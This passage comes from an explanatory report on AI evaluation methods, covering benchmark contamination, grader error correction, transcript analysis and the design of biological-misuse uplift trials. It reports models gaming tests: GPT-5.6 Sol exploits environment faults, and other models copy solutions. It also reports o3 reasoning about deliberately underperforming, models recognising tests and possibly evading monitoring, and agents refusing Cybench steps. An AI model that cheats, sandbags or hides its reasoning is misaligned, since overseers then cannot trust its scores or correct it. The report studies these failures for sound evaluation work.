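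A questioner that knows the answer may give it away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the clearest cases. Even with this check, the method can show that a model has seen an item, but not how much this raised its score. A model that reproduces nothing may still be contaminated, because it may have learned something useful without memorising the text. On one task, the hidden tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, but GPT-5.2 recalled the option from the project's release notes. Contamination therefore helps a model most on faulty tasks, where skill alone isn't enough.

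Other ways to detect contamination also have weaknesses. A developer can search its training data for test items, but a search for exact text misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't search the data. Evaluators can also compare scores on old questions with scores on questions written after the model's training, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did with mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025. But the new questions may differ in difficulty, and small tests detect only large effects. With 30 old and 30 new problems and scores near 50%, the gap has to reach about 25 points to be statistically significant.

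Benchmark authors can try to keep their questions out of training data by putting the files behind a password or adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks the file for exclusion. This works only if developers cooperate. Keeping the questions private is safer but more expensive, because the authors have to write new questions instead of collecting public ones.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests. Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

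AITE has so far provided little information about general-purpose models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all on interpreting images: 641 trials on quantum devices, 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on public safety events. In July, its table of models contained only an unnamed example. Even when a blind test prevents leaks, its questions still have to measure the right thing.

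Secrecy also makes faults harder to find, so they may go uncorrected for longer. Outsiders can inspect every public task in SWE-bench Pro but only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. Even if those 12 were a random sample and had no errors, the error rate in the full set could be as high as 22%. However, public benchmarks lose value as models learn their answers.

People who rely on a private benchmark must also trust its owner about who has seen it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know about the arrangement, and that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Outsiders therefore had a reason to doubt OpenAI's scores and could not settle that doubt themselves, although none of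 this shows that OpenAI misused the problems.

The Frontier Model Forum's compromise is to publish some test items and hide the rest. This would work better if the published items were a random sample and independent experts could check the hidden ones under a confidentiality agreement. The test's owner should also say who has access to the hidden items. When the questions become too old to use, the owner can publish them all so that others can see how sound the earlier scores were.

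### Graders that make mistakes

A language model can mark free-text answers far more cheaply than an expert, but its mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is *p*, the grader will on average report:

observed score = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

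The first term covers correct answers that the grader accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that it lets through. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed score + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 gives the biology developer's model a score of 50%. The corrected score is (0.50 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.35/0.80, or about 44%. The grader wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects, so the original score was about six points too high.

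The correction makes the score less biased but also less precise. If the grader marked 1,000 independent answers, the ordinary 95% margin is 3.1 points. Dividing by 0.80 widens it to 3.9. The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If they come from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers that experts labelled, the full margin is about 6.7 points. With a poor grader, the denominator is close to zero, so the corrected score is nearly useless.

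The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for this model as for the answers in the labelled sample. These rates may differ, because model graders can favour long answers or answers from models like themselves. If this model's wrong answers are unusually persuasive and the grader's specificity on them is only 0.75, the true score is 36%, not 44%. The labelled sample should therefore include answers from every model in the comparison.

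*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives advice on collecting these labels. The team includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Their advice is about programs that search transcripts, but it also applies to graders. People should label the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and several people should label anything subjective. The evaluator should repeat the exercise after changing the grading model. The sample should include both accepted and rejected answers. If it includes equal numbers of each, the evaluator has to weight each group by how common it is in the full set of answers before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

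In their own example, Dubois and colleagues used a language model to sort transcripts into four categories based on whether an agent refused its task. The model's labels matched human labels on 99% of 400 samples. This is encouraging, but the case was easy because refusals are fairly obvious and the researcher who did the study also wrote the human labels.

Evaluators can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity by using prediction-powered inference. The evaluator takes the model grader's average mark over many answers, then adds the average difference between human marks and the grader's marks on a random sample. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of 1,000 answers. Biologists also mark 200 other answers, rejecting 17 that the grader accepted and accepting four that it rejected. The adjustment is (4 − 17)/200, or −6.5 points, so the estimate is 43.5%. Its margin of error is about 5.4 points,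 compared with 6.9 using only the biologists' 200 marks. A more accurate grader would reduce the margin further, while a very inaccurate one would barely reduce it.

### Cheating

Even a perfect answer key can't tell an evaluator how the model got its answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. When it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) reports three estimates that depend on how it scores those attempts:

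| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by more than a factor of 20, although they come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, and below Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

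Counting cheating as failure is a sensible rule for comparing models, but it may understate what a model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without one. Counting it as success gives credit for skill at exploiting tests, which the time horizon shouldn't measure. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. Exclusion also makes models look too capable if they cheat more often on tasks they can't solve. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three rules.

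METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The better remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. This takes a lot of work, since each task may need different repairs and a more capable model may find new loopholes. Until an evaluator has done this, the range of estimates is more informative than any one of them.

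Cheating affects simpler benchmarks too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit. The company had found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and commonly measure it by counting how often a model writes, in its answers or reasoning, that it may be in a test. Dubois and colleagues provide a program that labels each transcript as aware, unaware or unsure, and records whether the signs appear only in the reasoning.

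Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested can miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so. If none of 500 transcripts mentions a test, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the model mentions tests in less than 0.6% of runs. But if the model mentions only one in ten of the tests it recognises, it could be recognising tests in up to 6% of runs. If it never mentions them, it could be recognising every test. Nobody knows what share of recognised tests a model mentions, so the absence of mentions is not evidence that it behaved naturally.

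A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect tests of skill as well as tests of behaviour. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Evaluators know this only because o3 wrote down its reasoning. In another case, the model considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and its score was the same as if it had never considered this.

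For similar reasons, METR would not necessarily be reassured if a future model misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat encouraged that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were easy to see, and it praised OpenAI for not training the model to produce more acceptable reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. A sudden fall in visible misbehaviour might mean that a model is safer or that it has learned to evade monitoring. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't distinguish the two, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Comparing behaviour in tests with records of real use can help, but a model may behave differently in the two settings for innocent reasons.

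### Reading the transcripts

Many of these problems leave traces in the transcript, the record of a model's inputs, messages, reasoning and actions. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for studying transcripts systematically:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database.
3. Read some of them by hand.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
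5. Build a scanner, a program or language model that finds those signs.
6. Check the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to repair a task or test a hypothesis.

The researchers began their own example because agents had done surprisingly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. When they read the transcripts, they found that some agents had declined to take key steps or given up halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" found only some of these cases because the agents refused in many different ways, so the researchers built the scanner that sorts refusals into four categories. They don't report how much refusals lowered the score, but a developer who saw only the score might have thought the agents were unable to do tasks they had refused to do.

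Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 agents on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which require the agent to follow the company's rules. They found that half the tasks were faulty. Nine had answers marked as correct that contradicted the rules, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents solved, on average, only 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts.

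The researchers found the faults partly by looking for tasks that agents nearly always failed. Removing such tasks raises the average even if they are fair, so the accuracy of the new figure depends on the researchers' manual check of each one. Another team had already found many of the same faults independently, which makes their check more credible. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent scored 38% on the same airline benchmark, so the original scores were too high for a useless agent as well as too low for capable ones.

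The transcripts also showed differences that did not appear in the scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Kirgis and colleagues collect other cases in which closer inspection showed that a score was misleading. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, had understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

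Better benchmarks would help, but they wouldn't make this reading unnecessary, because their designers can't foresee every shortcut. Success through a shortcut that exists only in the test is weak evidence of what an agent will do elsewhere, even if critics could argue that success by an unexpected route is still success.

The time needed to read transcripts is a more serious objection. Running 13 agents five times on 50 tasks produces 3,250 transcripts, which would take more than 500 hours to read at ten minutes each. Using language models to read them brings back the problem of unreliable graders. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising a particular behaviour is easier than performing a long task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than extra runs. Their τ-bench result supports the second point, since extra runs of 25 faulty tasks would only have made the wrong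 score more precise. However, they don't estimate how much time or money the reading would take.

An evaluator with little time can start with the most suspicious transcripts, such as very short successes, failures on easy tasks and runs that hit a limit. Reading these helps find problems, but estimating how common the problems are requires a random sample. If an evaluator reads 100 randomly chosen successes and finds no cheating, the rate of visible cheating among successes is probably below 3%. It also helps to check whether cheating occurs in successful or failed runs, because cheating that fails doesn't inflate the score.

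Evaluators should keep the transcripts after publishing a result. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in how it graded one FrontierMath problem. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI could re-grade the models' earlier solutions instead of running the models again.

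## How is a human uplift study designed?

An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with similar people who don't. Most of the design work goes into keeping the two groups alike in every other way.

### One person, two possible outcomes

A novice trying to grow a modified bacterium has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with the model and *Y*(0) without it, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model's effect on her is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she makes the attempt either with the model or without it. If she tried both ways, what she learned the first time would help her the second.

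Researchers therefore estimate the average effect over a group. They can't do this by comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't. Imagine 100 people, half of them good with their hands. The skilled half succeed 30% of the time alone and 40% of the time with the model. The others succeed 10% of the time alone and 20% with the model, so the true effect is 10 percentage points in both groups. If 40 of the skilled people and 10 of the others choose the model, its users succeed 36% of the time and the non-users 14%. The model then appears to add 22 points instead of 10.

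Random assignment keeps skill from influencing who gets access to the AI. On average, each arm gets the same share of skilled, patient or motivated people, even if nobody measured those traits. The success rate in the AI arm then estimates the average *Y*(1) for the whole group, the rate in the control arm estimates the average *Y*(0), and the difference estimates the average effect. A particular split can still be uneven by chance, and the margin of error allows for that.

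### A difference or a ratio

If 2% of the control arm and 4% of the AI arm succeed, the uplift is 2 percentage points when measured as a difference and 2 when measured as a ratio. "AI doubled the success rate" and "AI raised the success rate by 2 percentage points" are both correct, but the first sounds much worse. A rise from 40% to 80% is also a doubling, but it means 20 times as many extra successes.

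The difference between the two arms' success rates is more useful than their ratio for estimating harm, because it can be multiplied by the number of people who try. With 1,000 attempts, a rise from 2% to 4% means about 20 more successes. The ratio helps when the real-world baseline differs from the trial's, if the model can be assumed to multiply both by the same factor. But the ratio is very unstable when successes are rare. With 200 people per arm, rates of 2% and 4% are only four and eight successes, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3 percentage points for the difference and from about 0.6 to 6.5 for the ratio. Reports should give both success rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

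Other organisations also disagree about what counts as uplift. According to Kelly and colleagues, RAND defines it broadly, as any increase in human performance from AI access. NAAIMES asks whether AI "meaningfully" improves on a status quo such as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, calculates uplift relative to a threshold. Under such a definition, a rise in the average score from 30 to 50 might not count if the threshold is 60.

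The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes "centaur evaluations", which compare a human–AI team with the human alone and the AI alone, for a stated amount of computing and human time. If people score 40% alone, the AI scores 70% alone and the team scores 65%, a two-arm trial comparing people with and without the AI would show an uplift of 25 points but miss that the AI does better without the person.

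Kelly and colleagues avoid the word "uplift" where they can, because it presupposes an improvement. They prefer "treatment effect", which can be negative.

### The actor, the participants and the control arm

RAND's compilation covers both uplift studies and benchmarks, while the 33 guidelines from Kelly and colleagues cover only randomised trials. The guidelines rest on five principles: construct, internal, external and statistical validity, plus transparency, which includes letting others verify and repeat the work. Kelly and colleagues draw on long experience in medicine, economics and psychology, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following this particular set improves a study.

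A study of misuse should start from a threat model, which describes who the actor is, what they want and what resources they have. (A study of ordinary work would start from a use case.) Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the measure of success should follow from the threat model. For a lone amateur who wants to cause a public disturbance, the measure might be whether they finish a procedure with limited supplies. For someone who wants to poison a particular person, it might be how much purified product they obtain, with a harmless substitute used in the study.

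The biology developer's threat model could describe a novice who works alone with ordinary equipment. Kelly and colleagues would also have the developer write down how the model is supposed to help, for example by diagnosing failed experiments, and why it might not. Participants might ignore it, copy its errors or put in less effort. If the trial finds no effect, the researchers can check the records for evidence of these explanations.

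Participants should resemble the actor in the threat model in both subject knowledge and experience with AI, since either could change how much the model helps. Finding them can take a lot of recruiting. For the threshold study, researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking degrees, coursework and experience with language models by hand, the researchers had 527 usable "red teams" across four domains. Volunteers may still be more curious or have more free time than the actor.

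The control arm sets the baseline for measuring uplift. The table uses invented success rates, in which 15% of people succeed when they use a new model along with the internet.

| Control arm | Success rate in the control arm | Uplift from the new model | What the uplift measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No internet | 2% | 13 points | The value of the model and the internet together |
| Internet only | 5% | 10 points | What the model adds to ordinary search |
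| Internet and an older model | 12% | 3 points | What the new model adds to existing AI |

The same model could seem dangerous or nearly harmless depending on what the control arm can use. A control arm without internet access exaggerates the risk, because almost any real actor can search the web. A control arm with an older model best matches a release decision, because people will have that model whether or not the new one is released. But small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, as with benchmark scores, so a developer with enough participants could also run an internet-only arm as a fixed reference point.

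An internet-only arm is now hard to arrange because search engines show AI-written answers. McCaslin and colleagues, whose reporting standard has an appendix on uplift studies, list this leakage as a problem that needs attention. Researchers may have to block those answers, or accept them as part of the status quo and say so in their report.

Kelly and colleagues also want the two arms to use the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control arm. Otherwise, some of the benefit could come from a tidier workspace rather than from the model.

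### The task and its scoring

The task should be safe, since novices will make mistakes. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise against any protocol in which a probable mistake could create a hazard, even if every ingredient is harmless. They also want a task that very few people in the control arm can finish, because if most of them succeed without AI, the study can't measure much uplift. A task can also be too hard for anyone in either arm, so researchers should pilot it first.

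Finding a task that is both realistic and hard enough may take a lot of piloting, so Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making a realistic procedure harder with time limits, missing reagents or mislabelled samples. This is practical, but if the researchers pick obstacles that chatbots are good at explaining, they will find more uplift than a real actor would get. The obstacles should therefore also come from the threat model.

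Kelly and colleagues call for a single primary outcome, chosen in advance. A combined score is acceptable if the researchers preregister and justify the weights. An instrument reading, such as the density of a bacterial culture, is better than an observer's opinion. If people must grade the work, the researchers should remove anything that shows which arm of the study it came from, shuffle the outputs and use graders who have no other role in the study. Two graders should also agree well, for example with a reliability coefficient above 0.70. Blinding will be imperfect for written plans, because experienced graders may recognise a chatbot's style.

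Participants can't be blinded in the same way, since they know whether they have a chatbot. Those without one may become discouraged and stop trying, which makes the uplift look larger, or they may work harder to prove a point, which makes it look smaller. Recording how long people spend on the task helps researchers notice either reaction.

Paying participants can make their motivation more like that of a determined actor. But Romero-Severson and colleagues worry that payment attracts people who mainly want the money, and McCaslin and colleagues note that bonuses may tempt participants to break the rules. For example, a control participant might use a chatbot on their phone to earn a large bonus.

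Participants in the AI arm may also need training, because a novice who can't write a useful prompt will get less from the model than a practised user. If only that arm gets an hour of coaching, the trial measures the combined effect of the model and the coaching. Giving the control arm an hour of coaching in web search makes the comparison fairer. Separating the two effects completely would take four arms, one for each combination of model access and coaching.

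### Assigning people and keeping the arms apart

Before assigning participants to groups, researchers should measure each person's subject knowledge and experience with AI. They can then divide the participants into strata, such as daily chatbot users and everyone else, and randomise within each stratum. For trials with fewer than 500 people, Kelly and colleagues recommend randomising in blocks within each stratum.

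*Randomization and allocation, blinding and placebos*, a textbook chapter, explains block randomization with blocks of four. Two people in arm A and two in arm B can be ordered in six ways: AABB, ABBA, ABAB, BBAA, BAAB and BABA. A computer picks one of these orders at random for every four participants, so the arms never differ by more than two people. If participants are stratified, this holds within each stratum. However, staff who know the block size and the first three assignments can predict the fourth. They could then schedule a promising recruit for the AI arm, so someone else should hold the list of assignments.

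People who work together should be in the same arm, or those with the model will share its answers with those without it. If researchers assign whole teams, they have to treat each team's members as a group in the analysis, much as a benchmark analysis does with questions on the same passage. They should also use the same version of the model throughout the study.

Control contamination, in which control participants use forbidden AI, is likely whenever they work at home. Kelly and colleagues recommend activity logs, screen recordings or browser extensions to detect it. They also recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, in which every participant is counted in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did.

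Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. Suppose also that 20 of 100 people in the AI arm never use the model, and 10 of 100 in the control arm secretly do. The success rates are then 26% in the AI arm (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%) and 12% in the control arm (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10%). The intention-to-treat estimate is 14 points, although using the model raises the success rate by 20 points.

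Removing participants who broke the rules would undo the randomisation, because people who ignore a tool may differ in skill or motivation from people who use it. It is better to divide the 14 points by the difference in use between the arms (80% − 10% = 70%), which gives 20 points. This is the complier average causal effect, the effect on people who would follow their assignment in either arm. It is valid only if assignment affects success solely through use of the model, and if nobody would do the opposite of their assignment in both arms. Kelly and colleagues treat it as a secondary check. For misuse it may be the more relevant number, since a determined actor will use the model.

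Dropouts can also bias the result. If control participants who find the work hard leave early, the control group looks more skilled than it was at the start, and the uplift appears smaller than it is. (Kelly and colleagues give this example but say it inflates the effect, which seems to be a mistake.) Counting all dropouts as failures is a simple rule for a trial with a pass-or-fail outcome, but it can mislead if more people leave one arm than the other for reasons unrelated to the task.

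The researchers should preregister all of this, including the rules for excluding participants and stopping early. METR adds that AI companies should think in advance about which results would trigger new safeguards.

### How many people

The number of people needed in each arm comes from a formula like the one for the number of questions in a comparison of two models:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

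Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The arms contain different people, so the study can't gain precision from pairing, as a comparison of two models on the same questions can. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175, and *n* is 7.85 × 0.175/0.01, or about 137.

Kelly and colleagues set a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel claims that AI causes an effect. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and *n* to about 233. The table shows the chance of detecting the same rise with different numbers of people.

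| People per arm | Power at the 5% level | Power at the 0.5% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 76 | 55% | 23% |
| 137 | 80% | 50% |
| 233 | 95% | 80% |

The row with 76 people is about the size of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. At the usual significance level, a trial of that size would miss a tripling of the success rate almost half the time, and a rise from 5% to 10% nearly four times out of five.

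The number of people needed depends on the baseline as well as the size of the rise. Detecting a rise from 45% to 55%, also a gain of ten points, takes about 390 people per arm, which is another reason to prefer a task that few people can finish unaided. Comparing a new model with an older one takes even more people. For the rise from 12% to 15% in the table of control arms, the formula gives about 2,030 per arm.

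Some trials measure a score instead of success or failure. Where there is no earlier evidence, Kelly and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at their 0.5% significance level takes about 170 to 300 people per arm. With 30 people per arm, the power to detect an effect of 0.4 is about 10% at that level and about a third at the 5% level. Their warning that such a trial has less than 20% power is therefore correct at the 0.5% level but not at the 5% level.

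Testing whether the model helps one group more than another takes roughly four times as many people as testing for an average effect, or over 900 per arm in the main example. Few misuse trials could be that large, so a preregistration should label most subgroup results as exploratory.

### Is statistical power the right goal?

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* and make the bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. An expert gave some guidance to people who got stuck.

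On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one in the control arm completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. Mass spectrometry, the study's final test, confirmed proinsulin in three samples from the AI arm and two from the control arm. With so few people, a difference of one is very weak evidence of uplift. The 95% interval for the final uplift runs from about −30 to +60 percentage points.

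The researchers call the result consistent with uplift but don't claim to have shown uplift. No result from this pilot could have met the guidelines' threshold. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the *p*-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would have been 0.008.

The researchers also learned from watching volunteers use the models. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Some volunteers found its voice annoying or its questions distracting, and most relied on its text instructions instead. The o1 model seemed to fix the red-button problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Based on these observations, the researchers suggested that a possible safeguard is for models to refuse to give detailed instructions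 on operating laboratory equipment.

They conclude that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They also say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer. A study should instead record the number and kinds of mistakes at each stage and take detailed notes on how people use the model.

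They offer a rule of thumb for the size of the AI arm, based on persistence. An actor who keeps failing, with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, will make about 100 attempts on average. Even a 1% success rate therefore matters, so the arm should have at least 100 people. But at that rate, an arm of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success, and raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 people. A single success in the AI arm also wouldn't show that the model caused it.

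Kelly and colleagues have similar worries but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think false positives are likely and would set bad precedents, because the field is new and researchers have many choices about tasks, prompts and analysis. They also cite evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink by more than half when other teams repeat the study. They would relax the 0.5% threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per arm. They want researchers to treat *p*-values as a continuous measure of evidence, not as a pass or fail.

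The case for description is strong for a pilot, because a powered trial of a badly chosen task would waste a lot of money and only observation would have revealed the red-button problem. The argument against hypothesis tests is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to randomise and recruit more participants, since ten are too few to distinguish the model's effect from luck. The claim about go/no-go decisions also looks doubtful for AI companies, whose safety policies use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs.

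The stricter threshold protects against false claims that AI helps, but it makes real help easier to miss, which is a problem when a study measures help with dangerous tasks. At the 0.5% level, a trial with 137 people per arm would miss a rise from 5% to 15% half the time. A developer could then report "no significant uplift", so the threshold should never be used as a test of safety. A non-inferiority test, like the one for scores on dangerous questions, is better for that purpose. Kelly and colleagues suggest considering a related method, equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect.

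The two sides reach different conclusions but agree on some points. Kelly and colleagues also ask for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how the model helped or why it didn't. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal.

One compromise is to measure sub-task outcomes. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the procedure into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the previous one. If a procedure has five independent segments, and people complete each one 40% of the time without the model and 55% with it, only 1% of the control arm and 5% of the AI arm would complete all five. With 76 people per arm, that is about one success in the control arm and four in the AI arm, and the trial would usually fail to detect the difference. If the outcome is instead the share of segments completed, the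 power is close to 99%. It is still about 80% if a participant's results on different segments are correlated at 0.3.

Progress on individual segments may not lead to success on the whole task. If the model helps with four segments but nobody can complete the fifth, the average score rises without any increase in danger. Participants who are allowed to skip a failed segment also receive working material that a real actor would not have. The preregistration should therefore list both segment progress and overall success as outcomes and specify which one the decision depends on.

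A Bayesian analysis makes better use of an inconclusive result. Suppose four of 76 people succeed without the model and eight of 76 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 14, which is not significant by the conventional standard. With a flat prior for each arm, there is about an 88% probability that the model raised the success rate and about a 14% probability that it raised it by more than ten points. A company deciding on safeguards can weigh these probabilities against the consequences of being wrong.

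The result of a Bayesian analysis depends partly on the prior. Before any data are collected, flat priors imply that the two success rates will differ by an average of 33 percentage points, a gap that is hard to believe when novices are attempting a difficult procedure. Earlier trials could supply a more realistic prior, but only if their tasks and models were similar enough. Either way, researchers should preregister the prior.

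## What have uplift studies found?

Most of the best-known uplift studies concern biology, and their results seem to conflict. Two studies from early 2024 found no significant benefit from AI. Two from February 2026 tested much the same models as each other, but one found a large gain on computer-based tasks and the other found no significant gain in a laboratory. The studies measured different things, and some had so few participants that they could detect only a very large effect.

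### Written plans and answers

The earliest of the four was a RAND red-team exercise with language models from the summer of 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 had the internet and one of two language models.

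Experts in biology and security rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two ratings by taking the square root of their product, so a plan rated 9 for one and 1 for the other scores 3, whereas a simple average would give 5. They found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model.

The exercise could have missed a large effect. Three of the 11 AI teams lacked biology experience, and no similar team worked without AI, so the fair comparison is between the four teams without AI and the other eight with it. If such teams' scores had a standard deviation of one point, the gap between the two groups' averages would have to reach about 1.4 points to be significant. Mouton and colleagues think that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. They concluded that the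 models could not usefully help plan such an attack, partly because the models' problematic answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet. That evidence supports their conclusion better than a non-significant difference between a dozen teams does.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 100 people who worked alone. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, a random half could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five written research tasks and typically needed about three hours. Graders who didn't know whether a participant had GPT-4 marked each answer out of 10.

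Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students. Average completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though this may partly reflect the length of GPT-4's answers. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences were statistically significant.

### Did OpenAI's correction hide an effect?

The claim of no statistical significance depends on a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and made no correction.

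OpenAI compared the arms on five measures, for each of five tasks and in both groups, which makes 50 tests. Correcting for all 50 would lower the significance cut-off for each test from 0.05 to 0.001, though OpenAI doesn't state the number it used. With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test, a gain would then have to be about 3.3 standard errors to count as significant, instead of 1.7.

This was probably too strict. The measures are correlated, since accurate answers tend to be complete, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for correlated tests. Total accuracy is also a much more natural main outcome than, say, how difficult people found one of the tasks. OpenAI itself says that missing a real risk may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

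On the other hand, OpenAI doesn't report having chosen total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, so some correction was still justified.

A confidence interval is more informative here than either verdict. If the footnote refers to the biologists, the standard error of their gain was at most 0.88/1.68, or about 0.52 points. The 95% interval is then no wider than −0.2 to 1.9 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no help to a gain of nearly two points, with a modest gain most likely. "Not statistically significant" alone would reassure readers too much. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 "may increase" experts' access to dangerous information is a fair summary.

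Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether a gain of one point is dangerous. OpenAI tried using a score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score in the group with GPT-4 than in the group without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

The results also can't show that experts benefit more than students. The biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'.

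Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither report should count as definitive, given the limitations that both describe. That seems right, because neither study was precise enough to rule out a meaningful gain, and neither tested whether people could carry out what they had written.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with 153 novices that METR described, which tested people's practical work. The participants, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone and without instruction, using harmless substitutes, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA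 and producing a virus.

The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the randomisation, so the training could not favour one group.

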